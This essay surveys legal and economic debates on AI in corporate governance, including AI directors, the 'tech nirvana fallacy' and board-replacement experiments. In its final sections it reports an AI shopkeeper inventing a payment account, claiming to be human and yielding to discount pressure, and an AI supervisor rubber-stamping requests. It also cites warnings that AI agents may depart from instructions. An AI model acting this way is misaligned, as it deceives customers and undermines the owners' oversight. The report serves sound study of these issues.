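If a company has no human directors, its shareholders have nobody to sue for breach of duty when it is badly run. Petrin thinks that managerial liability might then disappear, or that the law might allow claims against the AI itself. He considers it "arguably more likely" that there would be a system akin to product liability, in which companies and shareholders "would be able to sue the developers and providers of AI software". In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin (2026) has since turned to a different group of claimants, accident victims, and how their claims against a company can lead to claims against its directors.

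Armour and Eidenmüller argue against making vendors liable, again mainly because the company using the software can usually prevent harm most cheaply. For example, a lender might buy a debt-collection program and give it last month's records, so the program hounds customers who have already paid. The lender could have prevented this by updating its records, whereas the vendor would have had to check the data of every lender it supplies. They add that a vendor's contract may limit its liability, and a court would have to disregard those limits to make the vendor pay.

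The first of these arguments is about harm to outsiders, so it is not a direct reply to Petrin. The second is, because the company that wants to sue is the one that agreed to the limits in the contract. The contract is a much weaker reason to deny a claim to outsiders, such as the lender's customers, because they had no agreement with the vendor.

The argument about prevention also depends on companies shaping their own software, which was more realistic when they trained narrow systems on their own data. A company that rents a general-purpose language model chooses the task and writes the instructions, but it usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. If a fault in the model affects every customer, the vendor can correct it once, while thousands of companies would each have to discover it and work around it. So Armour and Eidenmüller are right about mistakes in how a company uses AI, but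 for faults in the model itself, holding the vendor liable now often costs less. The law could require the company to compensate victims first and let it recover the money from the vendor, so that victims would not have to argue over which kind of mistake caused the harm.

Petrin's own proposal has a different weakness because it relies on product liability, which is a poor fit for ordinary business losses. Suppose an AI-run retailer orders $5 million of winter coats and the winter turns out warm. The order may have been a good decision that happened to lose money, whereas brakes that fail are defective. To decide whether the system was defective, a court would have to ask how many coats a sound system would have ordered. The business judgment rule spares judges that sort of question when the directors are human.

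### AI systems with a seat on the board

Möslein starts from the limits on what directors may delegate. Most countries don't define the core of management that directors must keep, but Swiss legislative materials list developing the company's strategic goals, determining the means to reach them, and monitoring whether the company is pursuing them. Möslein thinks directors who delegate to AI would also have to choose the system carefully, understand roughly how it works and, it seems, double-check its decisions. Their duty to inform themselves might also become a duty to consult AI, if its predictions are better than theirs.

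These duties could conflict. If directors hand decisions to AI because the decisions come too fast for a person, they cannot double-check each one and could at most review a sample afterwards. Möslein borrows a more practical standard from the German rules on automated securities trading, which require firms to have resilient systems, set limits on trades and prevent erroneous orders. Directors could meet requirements like these without following each decision.

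Sergio Gramitto Ricci considers AI as an actual board member under Delaware law and, according to Enriques and Zetzsche, suggests the Roman law of slavery as a model for its legal treatment. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund that the owner set aside, and creditors could generally claim from the owner up to the value of that fund. An AI system could likewise act for others without having legal rights of its own. The model is useful for deciding who pays but less so for keeping a director loyal, because a Roman owner could promise a slave freedom or threaten punishment, and neither would work on software.

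In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li (2024) proposes AI systems as independent outside directors that would sit beside human ones and owe adapted duties of care and loyalty. Li thinks term limits, external audits and fuller disclosure have failed to make directors truly independent, and that a machine could succeed. Li cares less about whether an AI meets the theoretical criteria for a fiduciary than about whether it can do what the law wants a fiduciary to do. Human directors would contribute the social connections that AI lacks, deal with difficult ethical questions, judge how relevant the AI's contributions were and act on the best of them. Li acknowledges that an AI director could be biased or opaque, or could dominate the board's discussions as a "super director", and hopes to contain these risks with transparency and clear guidelines.

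In *The Independence Illusion*, a defence of Li's proposal from May 2026, Resnick says an AI director would have a vote. On a board of eleven, a single AI member could be outvoted every time. Its influence would come mostly from its arguments and its recorded dissents, which shareholders could later use. If AI systems held most of the seats, they could outvote the human directors on every decision.

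### Is a friend of the chief executive any better?

Critics object that an AI director would have the biases of the people who designed it. Resnick, a law student at Stanford, replies that it should be compared with the directors companies have now. A director can pass every formal test of independence, with no family or financial ties to the company, and still belong to the same social circle as its managers. Management usually approves new independent directors before they join the board, so seats tend to go to people who have cultivated relationships with managers.

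Resnick's main example is the payments company Block, whose board agreed to spend $300 million on Tidal, a struggling music streaming service. Tidal belonged to the rapper Jay-Z, a friend of Block's founder, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because under Delaware law friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, Delaware's Supreme Court inferred a disqualifying friendship because a director co-owned a private aeroplane with the person whose interests were at stake. Resnick concludes that judges draw these lines largely by impression, and that rules on independence cannot remove the most common form of bias in the boardroom. Resnick argues that an AI director has no friends to please and no career to protect, and that people can test it and correct its faults.

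Resnick is right to ask whether AI directors would be better than today's directors. Shareholders have to choose among the available candidates, and a somewhat biased machine might be better than a friend of the chief executive. But Resnick's explanation of why human directors are dependent also applies to machines. If management chose the supplier, wrote the system's instructions and decided which documents the system received, it could replace a system that voted against management too often. Only people with access to an algorithm can patch it, and in most companies those people report to the chief executive. Enriques and Zetzsche make the same objection to corporate technology in general, asking whether the person who selects or controls it has a conflict of interest.

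A company could reduce the problem by taking the choice away from management. For example, shareholders could vote on the system and its instructions, and an outside firm could run it under a contract that management could not cancel. Resnick's argument is much stronger for an AI director chosen and run this way, especially in cases like the Tidal purchase, where the board needed someone who had nothing to lose by objecting. The AI would still depend on managers for much of its information, as human directors do.

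Resnick thinks the law must either favor independence, in which case AI directors may be preferable to human ones, or openly favor boards of well-connected people. It can do both, since boards already reserve certain committees for independent directors. An AI director could join those committees while other directors contributed contacts and experience.

### Keeping people on the board

Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, would let AI systems serve on boards with full decision-making authority, as a complement to human directors. Kelley argues that AI's analytical abilities could improve a board's performance and make its work more transparent. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, also wants to amend the requirement that directors be natural persons, arguing that AI directors can be useful in ways humans cannot and that the usual justifications for the rule fail.

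While the requirement stands, Kelley sees three ways to partly achieve a self-driving corporation. People could use a power of attorney, which authorises somebody to act for another, set up a "wrapper", a legal entity around the AI system, or amend the company's bylaws, its internal rules, to delegate decisions to AI.

The bylaw route looks the most doubtful in Delaware. The statute requires a board to manage the company or direct its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Armour and Eidenmüller note that, on one reading, this exception would let a company do without a board. But the exception does not cover bylaws, and Möslein cites a Delaware case that forbids directors to delegate duties at the heart of management. A company that wanted to transfer such decisions would be safer putting the change in its certificate.

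A practical drawback of all three routes is that AI makes the decisions while the human directors remain legally responsible for the company. Directors who have to answer for those decisions will want to read and question them, so the company gains little over using AI as an adviser. If the directors sign without reading, human control is nominal. Amending the statute, as Kelley ultimately wants, would end the pretence that a human had made the AI's decision. But it would also create a voting director that cannot pay damages or fear for its reputation, so the law would need another way to enforce the AI's duties.

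| Proposal | What technology takes over | What human directors keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hamdani and colleagues | Monitoring, including the choice and pay of executives | Choosing the algorithms, setting strategy |
| Yermack | Record-keeping that lets shareholders monitor directly | All their legal powers, under closer watch |
| Petrin, final stage | The work of both board and managers | Nothing |
| Möslein, AI in support | Decisions that the board delegates | Core management decisions, supervision of the AI |
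| Li, with Resnick's defence | Some of the independent directors' seats | The other seats, ethical questions, judging the AI's advice |
| Kelley | A seat with full decision-making authority | The other seats |

Whichever proposal a company adopted, someone would have to decide what the company should aim for. Petrin expects AI to balance the interests of shareholders, employees and others better than people do, because software handles complexity well. But if closing a factory would add $3 million to profits and eliminate 200 jobs, software can weigh the two only after someone has decided how much each counts. The company law scholar Christopher Bruner argues that technology leaves the core issues of corporate purpose unchanged, and he seems right on this point. In Petrin's final stage there would be no directors, so shareholders, lawmakers or the people who write the software would have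 to settle those issues.

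## What is the tech nirvana fallacy, and does the argument still hold?

The tech nirvana fallacy is the mistake of comparing real, flawed boards with an imagined, flawless technology. Enriques and Zetzsche, who named it, give two main reasons why technology will not replace boards. They argue that machines cannot do much of what directors do, and that the people who choose and control the machines have their own conflicts of interest, which will shape what the machines do. Advances in AI have made much of the first argument outdated. The second does not depend on machines being weak, and most of it still holds.

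### From Demsetz to CorpTech

The idea comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) objected to policy arguments that compare an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana approach". According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he accused the economist Kenneth Arrow of taking it when Arrow argued that free markets spend less on invention than an ideal economy would. Demsetz thought this settled nothing, because the ideal economy was not an available option, and that the useful comparison is between institutions that could exist.

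The passage, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), names three errors that this way of arguing can lead to, and each has a counterpart in the debate about boards. Someone who concludes from the failure of Enron's audit committee that software would have done better commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy. Someone who counts what shareholders gain from an open ledger, but ignores what the company loses when competitors read it, treats transparency as a free lunch. A plan that works only if executives choose monitoring software without considering their own pay assumes that "people could be different".

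In a June 2019 draft, Enriques and Zetzsche defined the fallacy as the prediction that technology will dominate corporate governance and even replace the board. In the published article, they defined it as the faulty comparison itself. The later definition is better because a prediction can come true even if the people who made it reasoned badly. But under this definition, identifying the fallacy only defeats a bad argument for replacing boards. Enriques and Zetzsche need independent reasons to show that boards will survive, and most of their article provides them.

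Enriques and Zetzsche use the term CorpTech for AI, data analytics, distributed ledgers such as blockchains, and smart contracts when companies use them for governance. A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. Their examples include a score, sold by the firm Equilar, that shows whether an executive earns too much compared with peers, and a system from the bank Northern Trust that records who attends a board meeting and turns the record into minutes.

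CorpTech excludes software for sales, research and production, but the boundary is unclear. In a fraud that began in the retail sales department of the bank Wells Fargo, staff opened about 3.5 million accounts without the customers' knowledge. The scandal cost more than $4.5 billion and contributed to the bank having three chief executives in three years. Governance software could have caught the fraud only by reading data from the sales systems, which managers run.

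Enriques and Zetzsche set the benchmark at "human parity", not perfection, and write that a system that made the board's decisions better than human directors would justify an algorithmic board. They have therefore already accepted the principle behind Resnick's reply to critics, that an AI director should be compared with the directors companies really have. The same standard applies to their own case, since comparing the software of 2020 with a diligent, experienced board would be the nirvana fallacy in reverse.

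### What machines could not do in 2020

The technical part of the argument begins with data. The systems of the time learned from past examples, so flaws in the examples became flaws in the results. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a study of Facebook advertisements for science and engineering courses. The algorithm was supposed to be neutral between the sexes, but it charged more to show an advertisement to a woman, so a given budget reached more men. Many compliance tools learned from Enron's emails, which were old and came mostly from senior managers of a company with abnormal governance. Small firms had too little data to train their own systems, while large firms had enough but might not want to give it to a developer who could become a competitor.

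Enriques and Zetzsche thought that better data might eventually solve these problems, but they saw no remedy for the fact that data describe the past. In their view, the answer to whether a company should enter a new market or keep its chief executive "cannot be found in past data", so these decisions call for human judgment.

Today's language models have removed some of these obstacles, since even a small company can use one without any training data of its own. Bias remains a problem, and may be a bigger one when thousands of companies rent the same biased model. The objection that AI depends on data from the past also applies to human directors. A director considering whether to enter the Brazilian market has no data from the future either, and relies on experience and on reasoning about what is different this time. By the standard of human parity, dependence on past data counts against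 AI only if directors reason better about new situations. Enriques and Zetzsche assume that they do, and experiments with AI managers have only begun to test that assumption.

Morally bad decisions can be expensive. Facebook's shares fell 9% in one day, a loss of about $36 billion, over its relationship with a political opposition-research firm. Enriques and Zetzsche call training machines in ethics an "impossible challenge", because moral norms are fuzzy and people often cannot explain their own judgments.

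That is a good reason not to write ethics down as a list of rules, but it does little to show that a machine cannot learn ethical norms from examples, which is largely how people learn them. If an executive asked a current language model whether to hire investigators to dig up dirt on the company's critics, it could easily explain how this would look on a newspaper's front page. It is harder to establish whether an AI agent with a target to meet would act on that knowledge. Directors face the same uncertainty about executives, who usually know that fraud is wrong but may still commit it.

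The last technical limit is what Enriques and Zetzsche call incomplete law. Statutes and contracts do not give a clear answer for every case, so when someone reports a possible violation, the right response depends on a combination of facts that may never recur. For example, a sales manager approves a payment to a foreign agent that could have been a bribe, and she reports it herself two weeks later. A regulator is already asking questions, and if she left, her team would probably follow. The company could dismiss her, cut her bonus, retrain her or do nothing, and its choice will affect whether the next employee comes forward. Enriques and Zetzsche conclude that a predetermined yes-or-no algorithm could not handle such a case, and they are right. But a language model, which is not that kind of algorithm, can compare the options, explain the case for each, and revise its advice when a director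 mentions a fact it did not have, although it may still recommend the wrong option.

Zetzsche presented the argument again in 2025, almost unchanged. In those slides, Enriques and Zetzsche still list ethics and incomplete law among the weaknesses of AI, which they call "(for now?) stupid". They expect it to struggle with political and highly context-specific matters for the foreseeable future. They were prudent to add the question mark, because their account of what machines can do is the part of their argument that has held up least well.

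### The unfinished contract

Many economists describe a company as a bundle of contracts among the people who contribute to it. These contracts are deliberately incomplete, because a contract that covered every event would cost too much to write and would leave everyone too little freedom to act. When something unforeseen happens, managers, directors and shareholders each decide what to do within their own powers. Enriques and Zetzsche describe the board as continually writing new chapters of the corporate contract, and they conclude that technology cannot simply execute a company's governance because much of it does not exist until someone decides it.

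This argument is convincing against smart contracts, and will remain so. A smart contract might pay the chief executive a bonus if annual profit exceeds $50 million. If the company sells its headquarters in a poor year and the large one-off gain lifts profit above the threshold, the code pays the bonus. A remuneration committee could at least have asked whether the bonus was meant to reward such a gain.

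AI is different because it could fill the gaps as they appear, as a board does. Enriques and Zetzsche acknowledge this possibility, but answer that people are better at complicated dealings with other people and will be for a long time. Their example is again Wells Fargo, which had to face several congressional hearings, lobby politicians and defend its culture in public.

The congressional hearings are weak evidence that a company needs a human board. The witness cited from one of them was the chief executive, so the example mainly shows why a company might need a human executive. Congress summons a bank's chief executive because it wants somebody who can be embarrassed, blamed and forced to resign. No improvement in AI, including better conversational skill, would remove that need, but a company could meet it with one accountable person rather than a board of twelve.

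Incompleteness matters more for another reason. If the contract leaves gaps, whoever fills them has discretion, and people can use discretion for themselves.

### Who chooses the software

Enriques and Zetzsche's central claim is that an algorithm reflects the interests of whoever controls its design or selection. In most companies, the head of information technology reports to the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Suppliers know this and design products that such buyers will like, because a program that regularly embarrassed the managers who paid for it would sell badly. This can happen without anyone conspiring or writing faulty code.

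Enriques and Zetzsche illustrate this with executive pay. In the usual process, a committee of independent directors takes advice from a pay consultant. Optimists have suggested that AI could work out the best package from all the available information, and that smart contracts could stop anyone from quietly making it more generous later. Enriques and Zetzsche reply that if the existing process favours executives, software that learns from it or works within it will favour them too. The "perfect" package it produces may be perfect for the people who control the process. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether chief executives are overpaid, but their argument depends only on the possibility that managers influence their own pay.

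An invented example shows why better software does not help. A company decides to pay its chief executive the median for comparable firms. Among twenty firms of its own size, the median is $8 million. Management argues that the company competes for talent with larger firms, and supplies a list on which the median is $12 million. Using that list, a program reads every public filing, makes no mistakes and recommends $12 million. A careless consultant working from the same list might have said $11 million or $13 million. The program eliminates the consultant's error but not the $4 million added by management's choice of list, and its precision may make the figure harder to dispute.

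According to the 2025 slides, technology can ease agency problems when managers' interests match those of shareholders, but "maximizes" opportunism when they do not. On this view, who controls a system matters more as the system becomes more capable. An excellent pay program, for example, will serve its controller much better than a weak one, which might not serve anybody.

This argument still holds as AI improves, but a conflicted manager would now proceed differently. In 2020, Enriques and Zetzsche pictured coders writing or tailoring software for a particular company under management's influence. Many companies now rent a general-purpose model, whose developer has many customers and no reason to favour one chief executive. The manager can control what goes into the model without altering it. In the pay example, someone in the chief executive's office types a list of comparison firms into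 the prompt, which takes a few minutes, costs almost nothing and requires no accomplice at the supplier.

Instructions in ordinary language help the board because directors can read them. Few directors could have found a bias in computer code, but most would notice that the list contained firms three times the company's size. They would be much less likely to notice that nobody had given the model a particular document.

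Enriques and Zetzsche also assumed that software does what its controllers want. *Are boards ready for AI?* (2025), a newsletter from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), repeats their warning and adds that machines can pursue objectives of their own but more often reflect their designers' biases. If AI agents sometimes depart from their instructions, "those in control of the CorpTech" will not fully control the company either. This complicates Enriques and Zetzsche's argument but doesn't support the optimists, because a board would have to watch both the managers who chose the system and the system itself.

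### What the board gets to see

Enriques and Zetzsche regard the board's dependence on managers for information as the biggest obstacle to a better balance of power between managers, boards and shareholders. They do not think technology will end that dependence as long as management controls the code, the data sources and the algorithms used to inform the board.

The board of a company that makes lifts might receive a monthly safety report written by an AI system that management has connected to the file of resolved complaints but not to the file of open ones. Every sentence in the report would be true, but it would leave out the open complaints. Before AI, the head of safety would have presented the figures in person, and an experienced director might have noticed her hesitate and asked what was missing. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that directors could become "executives' puppets" without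 suspecting it. Good directors have learned to doubt what a chief executive chooses to show them, but their instincts are less useful with a machine that seems to have no motive. The 2025 slides call this an "illusion of objectivity". The European Corporate Governance Institute's newsletter also raises the opposite concern, that AI might raise so many red flags that the board cannot decide which to deal with.

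Progress in AI does weaken the argument here, but only if the board has its own system. Management has always controlled information partly because there is so much of it. Even a board with a right to see everything could not read everything, so it had to rely on executives to select what mattered. AI agents could read all the lift company's complaints, invoices and internal messages and tell the directors about the open file. Whether the board learns of the file would then depend much less on how much the directors have time to read and much more on whether the agents have permission to look.

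Managers can resist giving permission on reasonable grounds, such as privacy, security and legal privilege. Executives who know that the board's system reads their emails will also discuss delicate matters by telephone instead. Enriques and Zetzsche cite the economist Bengt Holmström's point that a chief executive must trust the board before sharing essential information with it. A board that searched every message might therefore learn more from the records but less from conversation. That trade-off looks worthwhile for something like the lift complaints, which engineers and customers have written down, but not for an acquisition that the chief executive has only thought about.

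A language model is also easier to question than the scoring systems of 2020, since a director can ask it why complaints fell in March. But the model can answer only from the material it has. If that material left out the open complaints, the model might give a fluent and sincere-sounding explanation of a fall that did not happen.

### Why shareholders would not do the board's job

Boards also talk to shareholders. Large investors now expect to meet independent directors as well as executives. A McKinsey survey that Enriques and Zetzsche cite found that boards spent 9% of their meeting time on relations with shareholders and other stakeholders in 2017, up from nothing in 2013. Enriques and Zetzsche call this the board's mediating function. This is narrower than Blair and Stout's mediating board because it mainly concerns shareholders. Some optimists hope technology will let shareholders watch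 and question managers directly, so nobody has to mediate.

One obstacle is that companies cannot tell their shareholders what they want to keep from their competitors. Apple, for example, long refused to publish sales figures for its watch, although investors wanted them. No technology changes this, and better AI may even give companies more reason to be discreet, because a rival can now infer more from each figure they release.

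Another obstacle is that monitoring costs many shareholders more than they gain from it. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market and competes with similar funds mainly on fees. Two such funds might each own 2% of a company worth $10 billion. If one spends $3 million finding out how to vote on a merger, and its vote raises the company's value by 1%, or $100 million, each fund's investors gain $2 million. But the fund that did the research is $1 million worse off overall, while its rival spent nothing. Each fund therefore prefers to leave the research to the other, and neither does it.

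Enriques and Zetzsche considered whether software could bring the cost of an informed vote close to zero. They thought it would cost an index fund too much to develop. The fund manager BlackRock could afford it, but would fear a political backlash if it guided other investors' votes. That left Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, the two dominant firms advising shareholders how to vote, as the remaining candidates to develop it. Many people already criticise their advice as box-ticking. To tailor the software to each fund, the developer would need instructions from the funds, and most would find these too burdensome to provide.

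This reasoning is out of date because a fund can now describe its voting policy in a few pages of plain English and have a general-purpose model apply it to each company's published documents. If the research in the example cost $30,000 instead of $3 million, the fund that paid for it would gain $1.97 million and its rival $2 million, a difference too small to matter. Shareholders could therefore monitor companies considerably better than Enriques and Zetzsche assumed. But the fund can give its model only what the company publishes, so secrecy is now a more serious obstacle than cost.

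Investors who pick particular shares have more reason to monitor. Optimists about technology expected fewer of them, because in a transparent market nobody can profit for long from knowing more than others. Enriques and Zetzsche answer with a simple condition. Active investing pays when

R > I + T,

where R is the return from trading, I the cost of information and T the cost of trading. Technology may reduce R, but it also reduces I and T. If an investor's return falls from $10 million to $7 million while the two costs together fall from $8 million to $4 million, the gain rises from $2 million to $3 million, and the investor has more reason to be active than before. For activist funds, the condition has a further term, E, for the cost of the campaign. With a campaign that costs $1 million, the activist's gain in the same example rises from $1 million to $2 million.

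Enriques and Zetzsche infer that technology could produce more activism, and therefore more disputes for a board to mediate. The condition shows only that this can happen. If the return fell to $3 million, the investor would lose $1 million and stop. But the return cannot fall that far for everyone. Enriques and Zetzsche rely on an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, who pointed out that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect any, and prices would soon stop reflecting it. Some informed investors therefore always remain.

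Enriques and Zetzsche expected E to stay roughly where it was, because persuading people is a social task. AI can now draft letters, presentations and answers to objections, so campaigns have probably become cheaper too, which supports their conclusion. But when every fund has similar tools, many of them will spot the same badly run company at about the same time and bid up its share price before anyone can profit. It is hard to know which effect is stronger without data on activist campaigns.

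Their best argument for keeping directors in the conversation, which is unrelated to costs, is that an independent director may listen to what the chief executive does not want to hear. That includes some of the things shareholders most want to discuss, such as replacing the chief executive, selling the company or abandoning the chief executive's favourite project. Shareholders who suspect that managers will exploit what they say will also speak less freely, and their views may harden when nobody relays them from one investor to another.

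In 2020, Enriques and Zetzsche thought it very unlikely that AI could take over this work. They argued that investors exaggerate their demands and conceal their motives, so AI would have no reliable data to learn from and its predictions would be random. Their example of a machine dealing with people was Google's assistant, which could phone a barber to make an appointment. A current language model can conduct a long negotiation, ask the reason for a demand and suggest a compromise, so this claim no longer holds.

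Their point about trust gives a better reason for doubt. An activist fund that would settle for one board seat instead of three will tell a mediator so only if it is sure the mediator will keep this secret. An independent director can promise that. If the mediator is an AI system on the company's own servers, and the chief executive's staff can read the transcripts, the fund would be foolish to believe such a promise, however skilful the system was. An outside firm could run the system under rules both sides accepted, but somebody would still have to choose the firm.

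### Why competition among suppliers may not solve the problem

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition among suppliers would give shareholders software that serves their interests. A few firms tend to dominate software markets, because users find it costly to switch and the largest suppliers have the most data. A supplier could try to build a reputation for favouring shareholders, which might raise the share price of companies that used its products. But such a reputation means little when the supplier tailors the product to each company, since management has to help with the tailoring. Audit firms also had reputations to protect, and some still colluded with managers in the scandals of the early 2000s. Software suppliers would find it even harder to prove their independence, because no generally accepted standards existed for outsiders to judge their code by.

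The most basic difficulty is that the supplier has to please the buyer. Two products might cost the same and work equally well, except that one reports every payment to an executive's relatives and the other reports only payments that management has marked as significant. If the chief financial officer chooses, competition will favor the second product, and more competition would only make suppliers better at guessing what chief financial officers like.

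The 2025 slides describe this as a catch-22 because a company needs well-aligned managers to choose the software that would align its managers, and a company that already has such managers does not need the software. This argument treats alignment as all or nothing and assumes that the same people make every choice. A moderately independent board could choose a moderately good system, use it to learn more about what managers are doing, and use that knowledge to choose a better system next time. Enriques and Zetzsche themselves propose board committees to oversee technology and public disclosure of how companies govern it, and both remedies depend on partial improvements like these.

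General-purpose models also fit their argument about reputation better than the products they had in mind. They accepted that a reputation for serving shareholders is more believable when the product is standard. A model that is the same for every customer is about as standard as software can be, and outsiders can test it. A developer could truthfully advertise that its model reports every payment to relatives that it is shown, but the company's managers would still decide which payments to show it.

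### Whom the critique reaches

Enriques and Zetzsche direct the critique at "tech proponents", but they attack a stronger position than most members of that group defend. In their March 2020 draft, they described the group as claiming that technology could solve "all" problems of corporate governance for good. In the published article, they changed "all" to "a number of", which is fairer.

Enriques and Zetzsche's arguments about secrecy and passive funds apply directly to the open ledgers Yermack discusses. They show that open ledgers will not make boards unnecessary, but Yermack had not claimed that they would. He presents full transparency as an option that some companies might choose, as Enriques and Zetzsche acknowledge, and he foresaw several of the drawbacks.

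Their argument is a stronger objection to Hamdani and colleagues, who trusted algorithms partly for their "lack of side interests" but did not explain how directors who depend on managers for information would choose the algorithms independently. Petrin's prediction that properly programmed software would greatly reduce agency costs has the same gap, since the reduction depends on who decides what counts as proper programming.

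The charge of a tech nirvana fallacy mostly does not apply to Armour and Eidenmüller. They set blockchains aside because someone must still decide what the technology should record or execute. They also recognise the discretion involved in choosing and testing a system. Enriques and Zetzsche cite them repeatedly on the limits of data, and treat the self-driving corporation as a separate and "arguably fringe phenomenon". The two pairs agree more about the near future than their reputations as optimists and sceptics suggest.

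Armour and Eidenmüller trust software to follow its instructions, while Enriques and Zetzsche would ask whose instructions it is following. The difference is small for a program that ranks suppliers' bids, since directors can check the ranking against prices. It is large for a fully self-driving corporation, where Armour and Eidenmüller treat conflicts inside the company as largely solved and turn to protecting outsiders. That conclusion is premature, because the parent's managers choose the system in a self-driving subsidiary and can set it up to make their own division look profitable.

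### If people gave up control

Enriques and Zetzsche concede that CorpTech might some day keep managers under control better than human directors can, though nobody knows when. At the end of the article, they also concede that the central problems of corporate governance may disappear if humans hand control of companies to machines, but they add that by then people will have "more pressing issues to worry about". Their short summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, ends with the same remark.

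It is partly a joke, but it shows where the argument may stop applying. The case against replacing the board depends on human managers influencing the technology. A company without human managers would have nobody to inflate an executive's pay or hide the open complaints, so the critique may seem not to apply to a true self-driving corporation.

But none of the current proposals gives up human control in this sense. In Armour and Eidenmüller's scheme, the founders choose the goal function. Under Delaware's draft law, the owner of an AI-run company can change how the agent works at any time. Suppose a family owns 60% of a company and chooses the AI system that runs it. Each year, the system pays $110 million for supplies with a market value of $100 million, buying them from another business that the family owns outright. The family bears $6 million of the overpayment through its shares, and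 the minority shareholders bear the other $4 million, but the family's other business receives the full $10 million. The company has no managers who could be disloyal, and the software has done what the family set it up to do.

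## How have AI systems performed as board members and managers?

Enriques and Zetzsche's benchmark of human parity is whether software makes a board's decisions better than human directors do. In 2020 there was hardly any evidence either way. Since then, researchers have given AI systems and people the same business problems, and AI agents have run small shops with real customers. The AI systems did well at analysis and planning but much worse when people tried to manipulate them.

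### An AI board and six human ones

The most direct comparison of human and AI boards comes from the business schools INSEAD, in France, and Wharton, in the United States, and appeared in the Harvard Business Review as *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025). According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots debated the same business issue from the same agenda. The human boards met for two hours. The AI agents followed ordinary board procedure and debated without human help, using a structured memory.

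Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged all the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of discussion, and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost everything. Both sets of assessors found that the humans "hesitated and circled around options" without settling on a strategy. The humans made little use of the papers they had received beforehand, while the AI board cited figures from them, reconciled conflicting numbers, and attached next steps to its decisions. The abstract of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* calls the AI board's advantage significant, but neither it nor Stern gives scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

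The result about the papers is the easiest to believe, because real directors are part-time and receive more material than they can read, while an AI system can read all of it. The other results are harder to interpret. There was only one AI board, and a second might have decided differently. If the assessors worked mainly from transcripts, they may have rewarded the AI board for speaking in complete sentences. One of their complaints was that the humans' discussion was "difficult to follow", which is partly a complaint about style. The AI assessors may also have preferred text that resembled their own, though the human experts largely agreed with them.

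The criteria mostly measure how well a board deliberates. A case discussion ends with the meeting, so nobody found out whether the AI board's plan would have made money. The participants could also assume that the papers they were given were accurate. Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, point out that executives outside the laboratory face shifting problems, often with insufficient or inaccurate data. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a firm whose board approved a safety plan based on surveys of the firm's own employees. Incidents fell among the employees but rose at sites run by contractors, whom the surveys had left out. A board that quoted the surveys perfectly would have approved the same plan unless somebody asked who was missing from them.

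Yakubovich and colleagues conclude that AI boards will not replace human ones, but that directors can already use them to rehearse discussions and find blind spots. A few directors use AI in much this way. One Dutch chair asked a language model to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. Its answers matched three of them, and the board reopened its debate on the fourth. But very few of the more than 50 board leaders whom the INSEAD researchers interviewed in 2024 had made AI part of their board work.

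### A simulated car company

An earlier experiment tested AI as a chief executive. From February to July 2024, 344 people played a computer game based on the American car industry, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). heise online's *AI as boss* describes the players as students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each round represented a financial year, in which they chose among more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. They had to raise the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game.

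GPT-4o beat the human players on almost every measure, including profitability and market share, but the virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the students. After early successes, the model pursued short-term growth and profit so hard that it could not adapt when the game introduced a market slump modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had expanded more cautiously and coped better.

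The researchers concluded that AI lacks human foresight in a crisis. Their results make this doubtful, because the bank managers made the same mistake and also lost their jobs sooner than the students. The study also compared GPT-4o with only the two best students and the two best managers. That is a demanding test, but a company choosing between software and an ordinary manager would want to know how the typical player did. One of the researchers founded the firm that designed the game, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

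GPT-4o is now an old model, so its dismissal is poor evidence about current ones. The AI board in the INSEAD and Wharton experiment planned for contingencies, which GPT-4o had failed to do. But recommending caution in a meeting is easier than keeping money in reserve through several good years while rivals expand, and only a trial that runs for some time can test whether an AI system would keep those reserves.

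### A shop in an office

The AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have tested an AI system as a manager. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the shelves.

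Claudius lost money. Its most expensive mistake was buying metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and selling them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It also claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

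The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better. Claudius used newer models and had better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare, though it remained tiny, with a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter. The newer models don't account for all of the improvement, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and the employees gradually grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

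Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. This was a small test of whether one AI system can supervise another. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than a discount would have. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash.

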